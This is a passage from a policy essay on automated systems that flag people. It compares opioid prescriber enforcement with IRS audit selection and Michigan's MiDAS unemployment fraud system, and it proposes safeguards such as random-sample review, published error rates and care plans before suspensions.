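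Nobody seems to have repeated Soliman's or Donahoe's analysis with data from the fentanyl years. Donahoe calls for research on whether action against suppliers can reduce fentanyl deaths.

### Warning the health department first

The Opioid Rapid Response Program is a federal program for patients who lose a prescriber to an investigation. In 2018, prosecutors in the Appalachian strike force began working with the CDC on what would happen to patients after an arrest, and that work became the national program in 2020. The CDC runs it with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services.

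The program mostly passes on information. In each state it has "trusted contacts", health agency officials chosen partly for their ability to keep a secret. When agents plan an action that could cut patients off from their prescriber, they can tell the program's coordinators, who tell the contacts as much as the investigators allow. The CDC is not authorized to treat or refer patients, so the state has to find them new doctors.

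Rubel, Neubert and colleagues, in *Facilitating Overdose Risk Mitigation Among Patients Following a Clinician Office Closure*, describe a case in Connecticut in which agents planned to search the three offices of a psychiatrist who prescribed sedatives, stimulants and opioids. An investigator told the program about the search two weeks ahead. Twelve days before the search, the state's contacts learned the doctor's specialty, town and estimated number of patients, but not the doctor's name. The coordinators negotiated to release the name on the Friday before the Wednesday search.

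Once they had the doctor's name, state officials could look up the doctor's prescribing in the PDMP. They found about 700 patients on controlled drugs, where investigators had estimated 500, and learned that most of them lived in a different city from the office that would be open on the day of the search. That morning, the doctor gave up their DEA registration. A nurse practitioner and a recovery coach waited in a van outside to see patients who arrived for appointments. They could supply naloxone, start treatment for addiction and write short prescriptions to cover urgent gaps. The state also alerted pharmacies, emergency departments and treatment centers.

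Medicaid's contractors then called the doctor's Medicaid patients, trying each at least three times over more than three weeks. At least 46 of the 700 patients, about 7%, got a referral to a new provider. Others may have found a provider themselves, but most private psychiatric practices in the area were not taking new patients.

Health officials watched emergency visits for a few weeks and saw no increase in overdoses. This is weak evidence of success, because they would probably have missed a spike. If 2% of the 700 patients normally overdosed each year, there would be about one overdose a month. Tripling that rate would add only two or three a month across three regions, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. One hospital did report more admissions among the doctor's patients but didn't give the reasons.

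Health departments would need patients' names for better monitoring, but Connecticut's law doesn't let them have the names. They can get anonymous data from the PDMP, but they can't use it to call high-risk patients or to find out later what happened to them. A state could let health officials see the names for a limited time after a closure, which would give them some of the access that police often have.

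The program also works state by state, which would have been a problem for the Elliotts. A van outside an office in Beverly Hills would not have helped a patient at home in Georgia, and California's Medicaid program would have had no reason to have his phone number. His prescriptions might have shown up in California's PDMP, but someone would have had to look for out-of-state patients and contact officials in Georgia.

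State officials can also use *Responding to Disruptions in Access to Opioid Prescriptions*, a guidebook from ASTHO, the association of state health officials. It warns that patients with chronic pain who lose their opioids may be at greater risk of suicide, and its advice also covers a doctor's death or retirement. Including those cases makes sense because Sabety's patients had some of the same needs and no program to alert anyone.

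The CDC says the program's tasks include using health care data to assess what happens to patients who lose a prescriber, but the agency doesn't appear to have published any results. Because agents do not warn the program about every closure, researchers could use insurance claims to compare patients after closures with and without a warning. They would have to account for the possibility that agents give warnings mainly when they expect trouble.

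The CDC still described the program on its website in July 2026, but the program's current capacity is uncertain. The Trump administration has cut staff from the agency's overdose work, including a policy analyst who told Scientific American that she had supported health departments in 49 states. It is not clear whether the cuts included the staff who take the agents' calls and pass on their two-week warnings.

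## Tax audits and unemployment fraud as comparisons

Nobody has published how many of the doctors flagged by the DEA deserved it. Better records exist for two systems outside medicine that also relied on proxies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, uses software to choose tax returns for audit, and Michigan once ran software that accused unemployed people of fraud. In both cases, someone later checked the flags.

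### Audits chosen at random

The IRS audits about one individual return in 200. It keeps its selection methods secret so that tax cheats can't plan around them, much as opioid wholesalers hide their order limits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues at Stanford, other universities, the Treasury and the IRS studied 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

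The team also had nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had chosen at random between 2010 and 2014 and checked almost line by line. Ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS already suspected, but the random audits also showed what other people owed, so the team could work out whom a different selection method would have caught. Opioid enforcement has no equivalent, because no agency reviews the charts of randomly chosen prescribers.

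Much of the study concerns the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supplements the pay of low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. It is refundable, so the government pays it in cash to people who owe no tax. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child and have lived with them for more than half the year. At least about 40% of the IRS's audits of individuals involve returns that claim the credit.

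### Estimating race without a record of it

Tax returns don't include race, so the team estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood. Census and mortgage data show how common each name and neighborhood is among Black people and among everyone else. The team combined this information using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability *b* that each taxpayer is Black.

It then estimated audit rates in two ways. The first method splits each taxpayer between the groups, so an audit of someone with *b* = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer's audit and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer's. If *Y* is 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, then

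Black audit rate = Σ *bY* / Σ *b*.

The second method fits a straight line to audit rates at different values of *b* and takes the difference between the line's values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1.

An invented example shows why the team needed both methods. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, a gap of two percentage points. One town has 1,000 taxpayers with *b* = 0.2, and 14 are audited. Another has 1,000 with *b* = 0.8, and 26 are audited. The first method gives a gap of only 0.72 points, because it credits some Black taxpayers' audits to the other group. The second gives exactly 2 points. But if the second town is also poorer, and the IRS audits four more people there for that reason, the line becomes steeper and the estimated gap rises to 2.7 points.

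The true gap lies between the two estimates if both errors run in the directions shown here. The team checked this against about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and both errors ran as expected.

By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers, a rate 2.9 times as high for Black taxpayers. By the second method, the rate was 4.7 times as high. The results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were similar.

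Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. About 70% of the gap arose among people who claimed the credit, and the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The Dependent Database, a program that scores returns automatically without using race, selected about three quarters of those audits. No examiner reviews its selections before the audit letters go out. Black claimants also had higher audit rates than others who had underpaid by similar amounts, so differences in underpayment can't account for the gap.

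### What the model was asked to find

A tax agency can rank returns by the chance that an audit will find any error or by the amount of money it is likely to find. Bryant and Huang (2023), in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, give the example of two filers who are equally likely to have underpaid, one by $100 and the other by $1,000. The first method ranks them equally, and the second ranks the $1,000 filer higher.

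The first version of the study, by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), identified the choice of what to predict as one cause of the racial gap in audits. A model that predicted whether a claimant had underpaid by at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers than a model that predicted the amount underpaid. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) quotes Smith's explanation that people with lower incomes have less income to hide.

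The later version no longer attributes the gap to the choice between looking for errors and looking for dollars. Looking for any error widened the gap when the models counted all unpaid tax, but narrowed it when they counted only wrongly claimed credits. The IRS's main program for EITC returns is designed to find wrongly claimed credits, so the choice between errors and dollars can't explain what the IRS actually did, and the kind of error mattered much more.

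The table gives the first method's estimates for EITC claimants if the IRS audited 1.45% of them, as it did in 2014. The "perfect" rows assume that the IRS knew in advance what each audit would find.

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
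| Wrongly claimed credits, perfect | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All unpaid tax, perfect | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

A model designed to find all unpaid tax would have reversed the gap and found more money per audit. The largest underpayments came from people with substantial business income who hid so much of it that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. Mistakes about children were more common among Black claimants, at 27% compared with 16%. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the law contributes to this, because an unmarried person can't claim a partner's child even if they help support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

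Even if the IRS had known exactly which credits were wrongly claimed, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. Poor data probably explains some of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others'. The software is therefore more likely to fail to link an unmarried Black father to the child he is raising.

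The random audits also let the team test the IRS's own flag for children who don't qualify. Out of every 100 Black claimants with children, the IRS correctly flagged about seven and wrongly flagged about four. Out of every 100 others, it correctly flagged about three and wrongly flagged about three. The flag's positive predictive value was therefore higher for Black claimants, roughly 64% against 50%. But among claimants whose children did qualify, the IRS flagged 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. Both can be true because wrong claims were more common among Black claimants. The IRS could cite the first comparison to argue that its flag is fair, and an honest Black parent could cite the second to argue that it isn't.

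### Why cheap audits win

The IRS has a good reason to prefer credit audits, which a former commissioner called the most efficient use of its examiners, according to Bryant and Huang. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370 on average, compared with about $23 for any other EITC return, because examiners can do the simpler audits by mail. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that if the IRS targeted all unpaid tax instead of credits, the share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%.

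Combined with the predicted rows of the table, those costs imply that the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33 and find about $4,200 more. That is a high return if the IRS can hire the examiners. If its staff is fixed, the credit audits return more, finding about $180 for each dollar of examiners' pay, compared with about $29 for the others. These averages are rough, and they assume that a short mail audit finds everything that a line-by-line check would. But they show that the agency's budget can determine which taxpayers it audits, even when nobody intends it to.

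Mail audits also shift work to the taxpayer. The IRS usually disallows the claim if it gets no reply, and in about two thirds of EITC audits it holds the refund until the audit ends. Some people who qualify don't reply because they can't understand the letter or find the documents. An algorithm trained on those audits would wrongly learn that such people make incorrect claims, a problem called label bias. Bryant and Huang warn that this could make the algorithm select the same people more often each year. Random audits with thorough checks are less vulnerable to this bias.

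Political pressure also matters. Federal rules treat the EITC as a program prone to "improper payments", so the IRS must report regularly on wrongly paid credits, in more detail than on other unpaid tax. In *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, Cohn (2026) reports that 26.5% of refundable credit payments, or about $28.1 billion, were improper in 2025, up from 21.9%. The IRS projected the total tax gap, or tax owed but not paid on time, at $540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019. The closely watched improper payments equal about a twentieth of that gap, though the figures cover different years and aren't strictly comparable.

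### The agency's response, and 2026

In May 2023, after the study came out, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. Four months later the IRS (2023) promised to cut mail audits of refundable credits substantially. It had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and it said it would publish the results of its tests of two other selection methods.

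If the IRS had halved its audits of EITC claimants in 2014 and changed nothing else, the estimated ratio would have fallen from 2.9 to about 2.2. A gap would have remained because the IRS would still have chosen among claimants in the same way.

An outside review followed a year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The IRS had told the subcommittee that missing data and outdated models contributed to the gap, and it had introduced a new risk score. The subcommittee called the changes promising but lacked the data to tell whether they worked. It also could not verify the agency's claim that dishonest tax preparers had helped cause the gap. Black taxpayers made up 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all claimants, a difference far too small to explain a threefold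 gap. The IRS does not appear to have published results from the two tests.

Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for more complex audits. Its audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000 in fiscal 2024, while audits of people with lower incomes fell. Audits of both groups fell in 2025. New audits of individuals dropped by 30% that year and audit revenue by 35%, to $6.5 billion (CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*).

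Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focus on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. In *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*, Kiplinger expects the IRS to keep auditing refundable credit claims by mail. Fewer examiners and a rising improper payment rate favor that kind of audit. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the racial gap in audit rates for any year after the 2023 changes, so the gap may have narrowed, stayed the same or returned.

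### Michigan's automated accusations

An IRS flag starts an audit, but in Michigan a flag on an unemployment claim could become a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing it. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. State officials said it was designed to work "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

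Workers who later sued, and their lawyers, said that MiDAS compared what people had reported when they claimed benefits with what employers and other agencies reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. They said one source of false mismatches was "income spreading", in which the software took the quarterly wages that employers reported and divided them evenly among the weeks.

Suppose someone earns $650 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter while receiving $300 a week in benefits. The employer reports $3,900 in wages for the quarter. The software averages that over 13 weeks, gets $300 a week, and flags the worker for hiding wages during the seven weeks on benefits. The agency could demand repayment of the $2,100 in benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount ($8,400), and interest.

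The agency first sent a questionnaire, often only to the worker's online account with the agency. People who had gone back to work had little reason to log in, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. The software also searched up to six years of old claims, so the agency could ask someone in 2014 about a week in 2008. The questionnaire didn't include the evidence behind the suspicion. State auditors said the agency needed to do better at telling people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Auditors had also found that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approval and demanded the money back.

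Fraud requires intent, which wage records don't show. A worker who misread a form and one who lied can leave the same mismatch in those records, much as honest and dishonest prescribers can leave similar prescribing records. MiDAS inferred intent from a missed deadline or a ticked box.

### Counting the false accusations

Michigan stopped relying on automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to review them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that an early review found 93% of the findings no employee had checked were wrong. The agency's fuller review in 2017 covered about 40,000 such findings and found that 85% were wrong. Employees had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

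Depending on the review, 7% to 15% of the fully automatic accusations were therefore right. Epic's opioid risk score does about as badly, at 7%. But a doctor who sees Epic's flag can respond with a question, whereas MiDAS's flag led the state to seize wages and tax refunds. Some people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake, so the reviews don't show that every underlying mismatch was false.

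The workers' main case against the state, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The state fought it until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could recover money for the violation of their rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

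About 3,000 people shared the settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that they would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. But the agency initially estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). Many were ineligible for the settlement because of when the state had first taken their money (Michigan Public, 2022). A lawyer for the workers expected an earlier, broader settlement to reverse findings against more than 35,000 people and bring many of them refunds.

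Michigan later made the opposite mistake. The agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site. State auditors found that over one 20-month period the agency set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million, and they again blamed faulty programming (Michigan Capitol Confidential). The state has since hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to replace the system for $78 million.

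### How opioid enforcement differs

| | Opioid enforcement | IRS credit audits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that can settle a case | Charts and expert opinion, often disputed | Records of income and of where a child lives | Weekly payroll records, plus evidence of intent |
| Who bears the harm of a false positive | Often patients whom nobody flagged | The taxpayer and family | The worker and family |
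| Who decides | Agents, boards, pharmacists and doctors | Software selects, then examiners decide | Software, until 2015 |

Michigan could review tens of thousands of findings because payroll records still existed and showed what someone had earned in a given week. Tax auditors can usually find out where a child lived. Whether a patient needed 120 MME a day is a matter of medical judgment, and California's experts took years to judge a few hundred doctors. Reviewers could count MiDAS's false positives, but a similar review of pharmacies would first require finding the people the pharmacies had turned away.

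The unemployed workers also knew that the state had taken their money, so they had a claim, an opponent and a sum to sue for. A pain patient whose doctor quietly stops prescribing after a warning letter has none of these. The state can repay a seized tax refund with interest, even if that won't undo an eviction in the meantime, but no one can undo a patient's months of withdrawal.

Scrutiny also discourages honest people in the tax system. Bryant and Huang cite research in which people the IRS had audited were less likely to claim the EITC in later years, even when they probably qualified. This resembles chilled prescribing, except that the audited person is also the one who loses out.

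Opioid enforcement makes better use of human judgment. A person reads the charts before a board accuses a doctor, and a jury decides whether to convict. Human involvement seems to have helped in Michigan, where findings with some of it were wrong about half as often as the automatic ones, although employees may have handled different cases. But a 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. An employee who sees only the mismatch on the screen has little more information than the software, and a pharmacist who sees a high score but no diagnosis is in much the same position.

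## Testing and overseeing systems that flag people

Opioid enforcement has had nothing like Michigan's review of its fraud findings or the IRS's random audits, yet federal agencies are adding AI to the search for suspects. Their predictions will probably become more accurate, but whether patients and honest doctors benefit depends on what the software predicts and what the agencies do when it flags someone.

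### A more accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Improving a model's predictions does not remove label bias. A perfect model trained on DEA sanctions would predict exactly whom the DEA will sanction, including any doctors it sanctions by mistake, and would miss every seller the agency never notices. Changing what the model predicts can matter more than improving its accuracy, as it did in the tax study, where a model that predicted all unpaid tax reversed the racial gap.

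Adding data can make a model worse at predicting who will offend. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, examine what happens when a model that predicts arrests also uses data on where people live. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenses, so that person has probably committed fewer of them. If neighborhoods have little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Including neighborhood therefore improves the model's arrest predictions but makes it rank the two people in the wrong order by their risk of offending.

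The same thing could happen with doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two counties each have 1,000 prescribers, 100 of whom sell prescriptions, and that reprimands don't change anyone's behavior. Each year, investigators in the strict county reprimand 50 sellers and 45 honest doctors, while those in the lax county reprimand 10 sellers and one honest doctor.

| | Strict county | Lax county |
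|---|---|---|
| Doctors reprimanded this year | 95 | 11 |
| Sellers among them | 50 (53%) | 10 (91%) |
| Expected to be reprimanded again next year | 27 (29%) | 1 (9%) |

A model based only on whether a doctor has a reprimand gives all 106 doctors the same risk of another, about 27%. Adding the county predicts reprimands better, with a risk of 29% in the strict county and 9% in the lax one. But an investigator who followed these estimates would visit the strict county's doctors first, although those in the lax county are far more likely to be sellers.

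Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *Y* be the aim, *Y′* the recorded outcome, *X* the information a model already has and *Z* the item someone proposes to add. If *Z* rises with *Y′* but falls with *Y* among people with the same *X*, or the reverse, then leaving *Z* out generally improves the prediction of *Y*. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. An agency can check the link between *Z* and *Y′* in its own files, but it usually can't check the link between *Z* and *Y* because it doesn't observe *Y*. But if the recorded outcome differs from the aim only by random noise, more data help.

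The team tested a model without location on 25,918 felony arrests. Nobody can observe all offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. The test can't show whether that assumption is true.

Their medical example is more persuasive because it measures how well the models serve their purpose. Some hospitals offer extra care to patients with complex needs and choose them by predicted medical spending, a proxy for need. The researchers trained one model on 128 measures of current health and another on the same measures plus past spending and demographics, 150 inputs in all. Both predicted future spending. However many places the program had, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three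 chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect privacy.

### AI that reads the whole chart

Newer AI can read the diagnoses, examination notes and patient histories that pill counts leave out. It could detect that most of a doctor's patients have cancer, or that 200 visit notes are identical, which is how an investigator would tell a pain specialist from a doctor who sells prescriptions. It doesn't need to be trained on past sanctions, because an investigator can ask it whether the notes support a prescription. It also works quickly enough that an agency could review charts before contacting anyone. These abilities answer much of the complaint about ranking doctors by volume.

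The nearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns billing and requests for treatment, not opioid charts. *DOJ's Health Care Fraud Takedown Spotlights AI and Data Analytics* (Bhaskaran, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a provider allegedly billed Illinois Medicaid for 500 or more hours of counseling a day. Reviewers don't need to judge a patient's pain to recognize that total as impossible. Prosecutors opened an investigation within five days of a financial review. Indiana has gone further with a 90-day pilot that tests whether AI can both flag suspicious Medicaid bills before payment and assemble the case file.

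Medicare's WISeR program uses AI in six states to screen requests for treatments that are prone to misuse, such as implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors have blamed some of its denials on AI that invented clinical facts. These reports come from doctors whose requests Medicare refused, and they don't give an error rate. Bhaskaran and colleagues, lawyers who defend health care companies, advise providers to keep the records they would need to prove such a mistake. An agency could catch many invented facts automatically by requiring the AI to quote the passage behind each finding and checking that the passage exists.

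Even an AI that never misread a chart could be misled by its contents. The doctor under suspicion writes the chart, so a doctor who sells prescriptions can use AI to produce 200 different, plausible histories, while an honest, overworked doctor may keep thin notes. Charts also record other clinicians' suspicions, which don't fall equally on all groups. If a doctor has wrongly described a patient as seeking drugs, an AI that relies on the note will repeat the error. These are reasons to use AI for an early reading of charts but not to let it decide a case.

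A fair test would give the same charts to the AI and to a panel of pain specialists, without telling either which practices a system had flagged. The charts would have to include some from practices that nobody had flagged.

### Reviewing a random sample

An agency that investigates only flagged doctors learns how often its flags are right, but not how many offenders it misses or whether flagged doctors are any worse than the rest. It can find out by reviewing a random sample of unflagged practices. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly advise measuring the true outcome for a subset of people when measuring it for everyone costs too much.

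Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system flags 200 of a state's 10,000 prescribers. Specialists review all 200, along with 400 drawn at random from the other 9,800, without knowing who was flagged.

| Finding | Flagged (200) | Random sample of the rest (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate prescribing | 20 (10%) | 4 (1%) |
| Honest but careless | 80 (40%) | 140 (35%) |
| No fault | 100 (50%) | 256 (64%) |

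Without the right-hand column, the agency could report that half of the flagged doctors had done something wrong, and readers wouldn't know that 36% of the unflagged doctors in the sample had too. The flag is useful for finding illegitimate prescribing, which is ten times as common among flagged doctors as among the others, but it is nearly useless for finding carelessness. California's medical board had no comparison group. Its experts found some lapse in about 40% of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have found one in the files of doctors whose patients hadn't died.

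The sample also gives an estimate of how many offenders the system misses. If 1% of the 9,800 unflagged doctors prescribe illegitimately, the system missed 98 offenders and caught 20 of 118, or 17%. This estimate is rough because finding four cases in a sample of 400 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The system may therefore have caught anywhere from 7% to 43% of offenders.

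Random review is also hard to evade, because sellers can't lower their chance of being picked. If sellers begin to appear more often in the random sample and less often among the people flagged, the agency can infer that they have learned how it flags people.

If a specialist needs ten hours for each practice and charges $300 an hour, the 400 extra reviews would cost $1.2 million, twice as much as reviewing the flagged doctors. The agency would also be scrutinizing people it has no reason to suspect, which is a serious objection given the experience of the San Diego internist whom California's board cleared. A state could reduce the burden by having reviewers read copied charts with the names removed, requiring no reply from the doctor and opening no case unless they found a danger to patients. It might need a new law to get those charts, whereas the IRS already receives taxpayers' returns.

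### Publishing how many flags were wrong

The DEA's published figures for its 2018 leads don't show how many were wrong. A useful report would count how many of one year's flags led to a sanction, a finding of carelessness, or a finding of no fault, and how many are still undecided. It would show whether most flags were wrong and whether a program that did well in its early years was running out of real offenders.

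Publishing national totals of how flagged cases end would take little extra work, because agencies already track their cases, and the totals would not reveal an investigation to any suspect. A closed case does not always mean the flag was wrong, since investigators sometimes close a case because a witness won't talk. The specialists' opinion of the charts is therefore a better measure of whether a flag was right than the legal outcome is.

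Publishing an error rate can also give an agency a reason to flag only the most blatant cases or leave doubtful ones open indefinitely, since either would improve the figure. Counting any flag still unresolved after, say, five years as unconfirmed would remove the incentive to leave cases open. Publishing the estimate of missed offenders next to the error rate would weaken the incentive to flag only blatant cases, but it would also show sellers how small their chance of being caught was.

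### A level of harm that stops the program

A correct flag can still hurt people who aren't under suspicion, and error rates don't measure that harm. An agency could use insurance claims to track the patients of every practice it acts against, compare them with similar patients elsewhere, and decide in advance how much extra harm would make it pause.

Suppose that in one year agencies act against 40 practices with 200 patients each, and that 1% of those 8,000 patients, or 80 people, would have had an overdose or attempted suicide anyway. If the program pauses when the count reaches 100, chance alone would trigger a pause in about one year out of 50. If the actions raise the risk by 30%, the program would pause about two times in three. This check wouldn't work for a single practice, where the expected number is two. The expected number should be recalculated each year from the comparison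 patients, because with a fixed figure, changes in street fentanyl could also trigger a pause.

Without a stopping threshold set in advance, a system's shutdown depends on whether the people it harms can organize. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end. Their owners had abandoned 24, in most cases only after putting them into use. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so that share is not a reliable estimate for contested algorithms in general. In one case, an Arkansas algorithm cut disabled people's Medicaid home care hours, and no official could explain the cut to a beneficiary who complained. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after lawsuits, press coverage and a court ruling. Pain patients turned away by different pharmacies would find it much harder to mount such a campaign.

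A stopping level that counted only first-year harms could end a program that saves lives in the long run. Agencies could partly avoid this by basing the pause on harms that better planning would prevent, such as patients going weeks without any prescriber, and by exempting emergency action against a prescriber who is an immediate danger.

### Specialist review and a right to contest

Reviewers need the chart as well as the score, because a pain specialist who reads the chart can recognize a cancer patient, a practice that has taken on a closed clinic's patients, or a record that includes prescriptions for a sick dog. The person flagged can often explain such things even faster, if someone tells them about the flag.

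The Justice Department already limits how officers can use one tool. The U.S. Marshals Service uses Clearview AI's face recognition to help identify suspects, and the department's inventory describes a match as only a lead, which officers must corroborate before they act on it, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. A similar rule for prescribers would let a rank start a review but not justify a suspension or a refused prescription. The rule would matter most outside the criminal courts, since Medicare's administrators can suspend providers or revoke their billing privileges without a jury. In the 2026 takedown, they suspended 1,079 providers and revoked the billing privileges of 1,403 more, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

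Reviewing flags takes specialists' time, and agencies are short of staff. An IT official at the Agriculture Department has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough staff to review its flags can raise its cutoff to get fewer of them.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to letting people see their flags. A seller who learns of a flag can destroy records or run, and agents arrested the defendant in the Illinois counseling case at an airport, allegedly on the way out of the country. So the right to see a flag should begin when an agency first acts on it openly, since agents can copy the records before then. Doctors who are investigated and never told would still have no right to see their flags. Patients' risk scores and pharmacies' order limits involve no secret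 investigation, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

Disclosure also helps offenders evade the system later. Telling a doctor "your patients travel unusually far" reveals less than publishing every weight and cutoff, but a few hundred such explanations would let a lawyer reconstruct much of the method. Agencies should probably accept this loss of secrecy where a flag can lead to someone losing their practice or their medicine. Checking a random sample would help agencies see how much evasion results.

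### Arranging care before acting

Most of the other safeguards address wrong flags, but a plan for patients matters even when the flag is right, because a pill mill can have real pain patients and its other customers are dependent on opioids too. Under such a plan, before agents suspend a prescriber, someone would estimate how many patients take opioids daily, find clinicians willing to see them, and arrange short prescriptions to last until those visits. The CDC's response program does some of this when agents choose to warn it.

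The plan has to be a condition of acting to cover the cases that agents don't think to mention. This would cost money and, in places where four in ten clinics turn such patients away, might require paying clinics to take them. Delay is the bigger problem, since a reckless doctor keeps prescribing during each week of planning, and every official who knows about the raid could leak it. An exception for immediate danger would cover the worst cases, but agencies would be tempted to use it often. Agencies that invoked it could be required to start the plan the same day.

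A plan tied to official action would also miss patients who lose care or medication through private decisions, such as when a doctor reads a warning letter and stops taking pain patients, or a wholesaler blocks the last order of the month. Prosecutors who send letters could at least include the phone number of a clinic that accepts patients whose doses or doctors have changed.

### What federal agencies must do

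The main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI used for police risk assessments of individuals, identifying criminal suspects or detecting fraud against government services is presumed to be high-impact, as long as its output is a principal basis for action.

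Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven practices:

- test the system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system for harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
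- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the system. The agency can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and it can exempt small, short pilots. It must publish a summary of each waiver.

The definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. It therefore probably excludes a 90 MME cutoff or a simple ranking of doctors by volume, although such methods caused much of the harm in the opioid cases. An agency could also argue that a ranking only prompts an investigation and so isn't a principal basis for any decision or action. The memorandum creates no rights for the public and applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover state medical boards, wholesalers, pharmacies or the makers of patient risk scores. The Food and Drug Administration hasn't decided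 whether those scores are medical devices.

The Justice Department (DOJ) listed 315 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and rated 114 of them high-impact, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's article mentions fraud detection in the department's Civil Division but no ranking of opioid prescribers. The department's Health Care Fraud Unit, which prosecutes illegal prescribing as well as false billing, says it is a leader in using algorithms to find fraud. It plans to run AI tools on Medicare's claims data, and these seem to be the kind of system the memorandum was written for.

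The department was slow to comply. Before the deadline, the FBI had not finished the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and other parts of the department were in a similar position, Hansen reports in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. When reporters asked 28 agencies after the deadline what they had done, the Justice Department didn't reply and had not posted an updated inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It may have finished the work without announcing it. The department also withholds some entries and details, and DOJ's *AI Inventory* cites law enforcement sensitivity as the reason for the 2024 omissions. If a system that flags doctors is missing from the list, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't exist, the department doesn't count it as AI, or the department is withholding it.

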